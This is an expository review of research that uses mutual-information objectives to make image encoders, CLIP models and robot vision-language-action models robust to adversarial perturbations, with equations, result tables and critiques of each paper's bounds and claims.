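Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, started from a common way to train an encoder $g$ without labels, which is to maximise the mutual information between an image $X$ and its representation $g(X)$. They measured how much of this information an attacker can destroy, and called the result representation vulnerability:

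$$\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g) = \sup_{X'} \big[ I(X; g(X)) - I(X'; g(X')) \big].$$

$X'$ ranges over every way of changing the images within the perturbation budget. Subtracting the vulnerability from the original objective, with a weight of one, leaves

$$\max_g \min_{X'} I(X'; g(X')).$$

The objective $I(X'; g(X'))$ measures only how well the representation of an attacked image identifies that attacked image, and it includes neither the label nor the clean image. If the encoder has no noise and a finite number of outputs, $I(X'; g(X'))$ equals the entropy of the outputs, so the worst attack is the one that makes the outputs least varied.

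This partly solves the problem of attacks that swap classes. An attacker who can turn cats into dogs and dogs into cats can also change only the dogs, so that every output is "cat" and the information drops to zero. Because the objective measures information under the worst attack, an encoder with this weakness gets a low score. But the objective doesn't distinguish useful information from useless information, so an encoder that recorded only the background of each photograph could score well without recognising any animals.

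Zhu and colleagues proved a limit for $K$ equally common classes. Whatever classifier sits on top of the encoder,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{\min_{X'} I(X'; g(X')) + \ln 2}{\ln K}.$$

With ten classes, the limit on accuracy is 30% for an encoder that retains no information, although guessing gives only 10%. If it retains 1.61 nats or more, the limit is at least 100% and does not constrain accuracy. Worst-case information is therefore necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

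For two classes with Gaussian-distributed images and a one-bit linear representation, they also bounded the vulnerability in terms of $G$, the accuracy that the best classifier loses under attack. In bits, with $H_2$ for the entropy of a two-way choice, the vulnerability lies between $1 - H_2(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{G}{2})$ and $1 - H_2(\frac{1}{2} - G)$. (The paper prints these limits in the reverse order.) The lower limit can be small even when the accuracy loss is large. Suppose an attack can push half of each class across the boundary, which cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. To destroy information, the attacker pushes everything towards "cat", so that 75% of outputs are "cat" and 25% are "dog". This reduces the entropy of the output by only 0.19 bits, from 1 bit to 0.81.

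### Estimating the worst case

Zhu and colleagues estimated the information with MINE, using a critic that converts the image and its representation into two vectors and takes their inner product. Training repeats these steps:

1. PGD changes all the images in a batch together to lower the critic's estimate.
2. The critic adjusts its weights to raise the estimate on the changed images.
3. The encoder adjusts its weights to raise it as well.

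They first applied the estimator to the logits of existing CIFAR-10 classifiers. Networks with lower vulnerability tended to have a smaller gap between clean and robust accuracy. The highest worst-case estimate, for an adversarially trained network, was 1.08 nats, which limits accuracy to 77%. Adversarially trained networks had robust accuracies of around 50%.

The limit of 77% is valid only if the estimate of 1.08 nats is not too low, and it is too low. On a test set of 10,000 images, ten real-valued logits are enough to identify each image, so they contain $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.2$ nats about it, far more than the 1.61 at which the theorem no longer sets any limit. The estimate includes only the information that the critic could find in the logits, so it is closer to usable information than to mutual information, which may be why it tracks robustness at all.

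Zhu and colleagues then trained an encoder with 64 outputs on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images and used labels to train a small classifier on top. The table gives accuracy in percent, with attacks at 8/255.

| Encoder trained on | Classifier training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, clean images | ordinary | 58.77 | 0.22 |
| Mutual information, clean images | adversarial | 29.75 | 15.08 |
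| Worst-case mutual information | ordinary | 62.54 | 14.06 |
| Worst-case mutual information | adversarial | 52.34 | 31.52 |
| Labels (whole network) | ordinary | 86.33 | 0.07 |
| Labels (whole network) | adversarial | 70.71 | 40.50 |

With adversarial training of the classifier, the new objective doubles the robust accuracy of ordinary information maximisation and raises clean accuracy by more than 20 points. But a network trained adversarially with labels does better still on both measures, by 9 and 18 points. On MNIST, the gap in robust accuracy is 35 points.

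The encoder also retains information an attacker can exploit. With ordinary training, the classifier's robust accuracy peaked at 27.53% but ended at 14.06%, which suggests it gradually learned to rely on fragile features.

The training attack targets the information estimate, while the test attack targets the finished classifier's label loss, which is the right target for measuring accuracy. However, the test attack was PGD with only seven steps on CIFAR-10 and ten on the other datasets, so the robust accuracies could be lower under AutoAttack.

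### Natural and adversarial mutual information

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, objected that an attacked image contains both the original and the attacker's change. Maximising the information that a model's output carries about the attacked image could make the output depend more on the change. They wrote the attacked image as $\tilde X = X + N$, where $N$ is the change, and split the information in the output $Z$ accordingly:

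$$I(\tilde X; Z) \approx \underbrace{I(X; Z)}_{\text{natural}} + \underbrace{I(N; Z)}_{\text{adversarial}}.$$

Their defence, NAMID, aims to raise the natural part and lower the adversarial part.

The approximation assumes that $X$ and $N$ share little information about the output and drops the term for it, but for many attacks this term is not small. An attack without random steps computes $N$ from the image and its label. If the image determines the label, then $N$ adds no information about the output beyond what $X$ provides, and the shared term equals $I(N;Z)$. For a network without noise, $I(\tilde X; Z)$ then equals $I(X; Z)$ exactly, so there is no separate adversarial part to remove. PGD's random starting point makes $N$ slightly less dependent on the image, but not by as much as the method needs.

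NAMID uses estimates from two networks rather than the exact quantities. Zhou and colleagues first trained these networks to maximise information in the usual way, one on clean images and the other on attacked ones. The estimates hardly differed between clean and attacked images, so the researchers changed the training objectives. With $z$ for the model's output on a clean image and $\tilde z$ for its output on the attacked version, the natural estimator $E_n$ maximises $E_n(z) - E_n(\tilde z)$, and the adversarial estimator $E_a$ maximises $E_a(\tilde z) - E_a(z)$. Both learn only from images for which the attack turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.

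The new objectives make the estimators more sensitive, but the estimators no longer estimate mutual information. Subtracting one estimate from another removes any guarantee that the result is a bound. The two networks are now detectors, one for outputs that look clean and one for outputs that look attacked.

Training the defended model then takes four steps:

1. Ten steps of PGD attack each image through the label loss.
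2. The method selects the images that the model classifies correctly without the attack and wrongly with it.
3. The fixed estimators score the clean and attacked outputs of those images.
4. The model minimises the usual adversarial training loss plus five times the information loss.

For $m$ selected images, the information loss is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big[ \ell\big(E_n(\tilde z_i), E_n(z_i)\big) + \ell\big(E_a(\tilde z_i), E_a(z_i)\big) + \lambda \big(E_a(\tilde z_i) - E_n(\tilde z_i)\big) \Big],$$

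where $\ell$ is one minus the cosine similarity. Only the last part raises the natural estimate and lowers the adversarial one, and its weight $\lambda$ is 0.1. The first two parts, with a weight of one each, match the estimators' values for the attacked image to those for the clean image. NAMID is thus largely another matching defence, with learned scores in place of logits or embeddings.

The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. WMIM, a baseline modelled on the work of Zhu and colleagues, adds the unsplit information about the attacked image to adversarial training. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

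| Method | Clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.39 | 42.38 | 39.01 |
| WMIM | 80.32 | 40.76 | 36.05 |
| NAMID | 83.41 | 44.79 | 39.26 |
| TRADES | 80.70 | 46.29 | 42.71 |
| TRADES with NAMID | 80.67 | 47.53 | 43.39 |
| MART | 78.21 | 50.23 | 43.96 |
| MART with NAMID | 78.38 | 51.69 | 44.42 |

NAMID adds between 1.2 and 2.4 points under PGD but only between 0.3 and 0.7 under AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet, the gains under AutoAttack are between 0.3 and 1.0. The estimators are not used at test time, so these white-box attacks cover the whole model, even though none of them targets the information loss. The gains are probably real, but they are small compared with the effect of the training recipe. In tests by Takahashi and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training was almost nine points more robust under AutoAttack than in the NAMID experiments, at nearly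 the same clean accuracy.

WMIM, which maximises information about the attacked image, made adversarial training three points less robust under AutoAttack and also lowered clean accuracy. This supports the objection that more information is not always better, whether or not the proposed split is sound.

### Information objectives in vision-language models

In work on several recent CLIP defences, researchers criticise matching losses but do not adopt an information measure. Lu and colleagues matched Dirichlet distributions instead of probabilities, and Cui and colleagues changed how much embedding matching penalises changes in each direction. Both methods still compare the new model's output with a fixed or clean target.

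*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) tests several losses for encoders that handle images, video and other inputs, including InfoNCE between clean and attacked embeddings. This loss trains a projection head to make each attacked embedding more similar to its own clean version than to the other embeddings in the batch. Its stated advantages are that it needs no class-level supervision and depends only on relative similarities.

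This objective differs from embedding matching, but it also leaves important changes unpenalised. Suppose an attacked embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with its own clean version and at most 0.3 with every other image in the batch. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the InfoNCE loss is practically zero, even though the squared distance between the attacked and clean embeddings is 0.8, larger than any that Cui and colleagues measured for a fine-tuned CLIP. A much smaller shift can change which candidate text matches the image best, so keeping the image identifiable does not ensure that it still matches its class name.

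CLIP's pre-training loss addresses this, because it compares images with texts. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) used it for adversarial training from the start of pre-training. Its attack changes images so that the model matches them with the wrong texts, and training teaches the model to match them correctly. The paper reports that the resulting model, ΔCLIP, keeps its zero-shot abilities, whereas brief fine-tuning on ImageNet greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. But few groups have the resources to repeat CLIP's pre-training with attacks.

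### AdvFLYP

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, tested a cheaper version. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes an existing CLIP on attacked web images with their own captions. The idea comes from FLYP, an earlier method that fine-tuned CLIP on clean images with its contrastive loss. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between attacked image $i$ and text $j$. The loss is

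$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first part of the loss measures how well the model matches each image to its text, and the second measures how well it matches each text to its image. Both have the form of InfoNCE, so a low loss guarantees that the attacked images retain information about their captions. With a batch of 256, it can guarantee at most 8 bits.

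The first part of AdvFLYP's loss is also TeCoA's cross-entropy, with the captions in the batch as candidate texts. TeCoA uses the same 1,000 class names throughout training, while AdvFLYP uses a new list of captions for each batch, which comes closer to covering the many lists users might write.

Xing and colleagues used a million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, because CLIP's own training data are not public. They changed the 256 images in each batch jointly, using two steps of PGD at 1/255 to raise the loss, and then updated only the image encoder. Updating the text encoder too lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about four points.

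A fuller version of the method adds two matching terms. The logit term contains the same two KL divergences as PMG-AFT, with the captions in the batch as candidate texts. With $\mathbf r_\theta$ and $\mathbf r_0$ for the new and the frozen encoder's embeddings, the feature term penalises, for each attacked image $x'$,

$$\|\mathbf r_\theta(x') - \mathbf r_0(x')\|_2 + \|\mathbf r_\theta(x') - \mathbf r_\theta(x)\|_2 .$$

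The table gives mean accuracy in percent over 14 datasets, with attacks at 1/255. PGD and Carlini–Wagner took ten steps each.

| Method | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 33.77 | 33.04 | 32.17 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 35.85 | 34.87 | 33.89 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28 | 37.93 | 38.24 | 0.07 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 21.92 | 23.35 | 20.97 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27 | 35.99 | 35.90 | 34.94 |
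| AdvFLYP with both matching terms | 55.84 | 39.15 | 38.30 | 37.74 |

AdvFLYP alone is about three points better than TeCoA on both clean and attacked images, but only one point more robust than PMG-AFT. It loses about one point between PGD and AutoAttack, so its advantage does not depend on a weak attack. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, twice the training budget, AdvFLYP keeps 19.01% accuracy under AutoAttack and PMG-AFT keeps 17.00%. At 4/255, neither exceeds 5%.

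All these attacks target the class names of the test datasets, and none maximises the contrastive loss or the feature distance. This matters little for classification, because the attacks act directly on the scores that determine the answer.

Two baseline results call for caution. FARE is far less robust here than in the comparison by Cui and colleagues, so the training settings may not have suited it. TGA-ZSR collapses under AutoAttack here but did not in that comparison. Yu and colleagues used smaller weights for the attention terms in their own AutoAttack test, which may have prevented the collapse.

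### What the matching terms add

The matching terms add about as much robustness as switching from TeCoA to AdvFLYP. The next table gives accuracy in percent for each combination, with AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Added terms | AdvFLYP, clean | AdvFLYP, robust | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.27 | 34.94 | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| Logits | 53.86 | 37.40 | 54.25 | 33.89 |
| Features | 57.50 | 35.01 | 52.31 | 32.94 |
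| Both | 55.84 | 37.74 | 54.22 | 33.88 |

In AdvFLYP, logit matching raises robustness and feature matching raises clean accuracy. Xing and colleagues suggest that attacks on noisy web pairs distort embeddings more than attacks on class labels do, which leaves more distortion for feature matching to correct. In TeCoA, feature matching adds nothing when logit matching is already used.

The contrastive loss reduces drift even without these terms. On 256 ImageNet images, the average angle between an image's clean and attacked embeddings was about 34 degrees in the original CLIP, 7 degrees after AdvFLYP, and 6 degrees when both matching terms were added. Keeping attacked images close to their captions therefore also kept them close to their clean versions, much as embedding matching does, although the contrastive loss never compares attacked images with clean ones.

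Varying the batch size roughly tests whether InfoNCE's limit holds back robustness. If it does, larger batches should help, since going from 256 to 1,024 pairs raises the limit from 8 bits to 10. Models trained with batches smaller than 256 performed poorly on both clean and attacked images, but batches of 512 and 1,024 improved clean accuracy and reduced robustness. Xing and colleagues suggest that a joint attack on more images is harder to optimise, so the model trains on weaker adversarial examples. The strength of the training attack may therefore matter more than the tightness of the bound.

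### The loss or the data

AdvFLYP changes TeCoA's loss, texts and images at once. Xing and colleagues also trained several intermediate versions, which help separate the effects of these changes. The table gives mean accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 on the same 14 datasets.

| Images | Texts | Main loss | Matching terms | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | class names | cross-entropy | none | 32.17 |
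| ImageNet | class names | contrastive | none | 31.23 |
| Web | web captions | contrastive | none | 34.94 |
| ImageNet | class names | cross-entropy | logits | 33.89 |
| ImageNet | class names | contrastive | logits | 33.33 |
| ImageNet | generated captions | contrastive | both | 36.93 |
| Web | web captions | contrastive | both | 37.74 |

With class names as texts, replacing cross-entropy with the contrastive loss slightly lowers robustness. The contrastive loss is at a disadvantage here because, when two images in a batch share a class, it treats their identical texts as wrong answers for each other. If the 1,000 classes are equally common, this affects about 22% of the images in a batch of 256. Still, the result doesn't suggest that the contrastive loss by itself makes CLIP more robust.

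Replacing the class names with generated captions gives the largest gain, 3.6 points. Part of this gain may come from the feature term, which only the captioned version includes, but in AdvFLYP that term adds at most 0.3 points of robustness. Using web images with their own captions adds another 0.8 points. Captions also accounted for most of the gain over FARE in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*.

Most of the effect therefore comes from the data, especially the texts. The contrastive loss matters because it can use those texts by treating each caption as its own class, whereas cross-entropy over a fixed list of classes can't accommodate a million different captions.

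More data also raised the full method's accuracy under AutoAttack, from 31.79% with 100,000 web pairs to 37.74% with a million. Without attacks, fine-tuning on 100,000 web pairs left CLIP's mean accuracy practically unchanged at 62.14%, while fine-tuning on the same number of ImageNet images lowered it to 60.46%.

AdvFLYP's gain also depends on the test images. On ImageNet itself, PMG-AFT is eight points more robust than the full AdvFLYP under PGD. On drawings, paintings and unusual photographs of similar classes, AdvFLYP leads by only 0.3 to 1.5 points.

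The comparison lacks a matching method trained on the same web images. FARE would be the obvious choice because it needs no labels, but Xing and colleagues trained it only on ImageNet. Cui and colleagues trained matching methods on captioned web images but tested those models on retrieval rather than classification.

### A bound on capability and robustness

Other work uses mutual information to study how robust any model could be. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, studies vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movement. An attack at 16/255 cuts the success rate of one such model, OpenVLA, from 95% to under 5% on a standard set of tasks.

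Let $A^\star$ be the action an expert would take, $A$ the model's action on the clean input $X$, and $\tilde A$ its action on the attacked input $\tilde X = X + \delta$. Tai proves that

$$\underbrace{I(A^\star; A)}_{\text{capability}} + \underbrace{I(A;\tilde A) - I(A;\delta)}_{\text{robustness}} \;\le\; H(A^\star) + I(X;\tilde X).$$

The theorem requires a finite set of actions. Continuous movements qualify if they are rounded to the robot's precision. The theorem also requires that the attacked action depend only on the attacked input and independent randomness in the model. The attacker may know the model and adapt to each image.

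The proof uses three facts. Capability cannot exceed the entropy of the expert's actions. The two actions cannot share more information than the two inputs from which the model computes them, by the data-processing inequality. The subtracted term, $I(A;\delta)$, cannot be negative.

Tai's conclusion that models must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget does not follow from the theorem. The proof limits the two quantities separately, so a model can have a high value of one without giving up any of the other. For OpenVLA, the expert's actions have an entropy of about 26 nats, while the inputs share up to about 5,000 nats at a perturbation size of 4/255. A model that always chose the expert's action, whether or not it was attacked, would use at most 52 nats of that budget.

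A tighter version, based on what the model's image encoder transmits, reduces the budget to between 86 and 142 nats at 8/255. This is still too large to force a trade-off. OpenVLA's actions consist of seven numbers with 256 possible values each, so their entropy is at most 38.8 nats, and capability and robustness together therefore cannot exceed about 65 nats. Tai reports no violations in 308 test settings, but OpenVLA could not have violated the bound at these budgets.

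Another problem with the definition of robustness is the term $I(A;\delta)$, which Tai subtracts so that a model cannot score well by copying the attacker's change into its action. PGD computes a different change for each image, so the change can identify the image and therefore the clean action. When it does, the subtracted term equals the entire entropy of the clean actions, and robustness is at most zero, even if the attack never changes the model's actions. Tai's estimates of the term are small for ordinarily trained models, probably because this dependence is hard to detect from a few hundred samples.

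One of the paper's practical proposals avoids the loose budget. It divides the information shared by the clean and attacked actions by the entropy of the clean actions, to measure what fraction of the model's behaviour is preserved under attack. The ratio needs no expert labels and can be used to compare robots with different kinds of action. However, a robot that consistently swapped left and right turns under attack would still get a perfect score.
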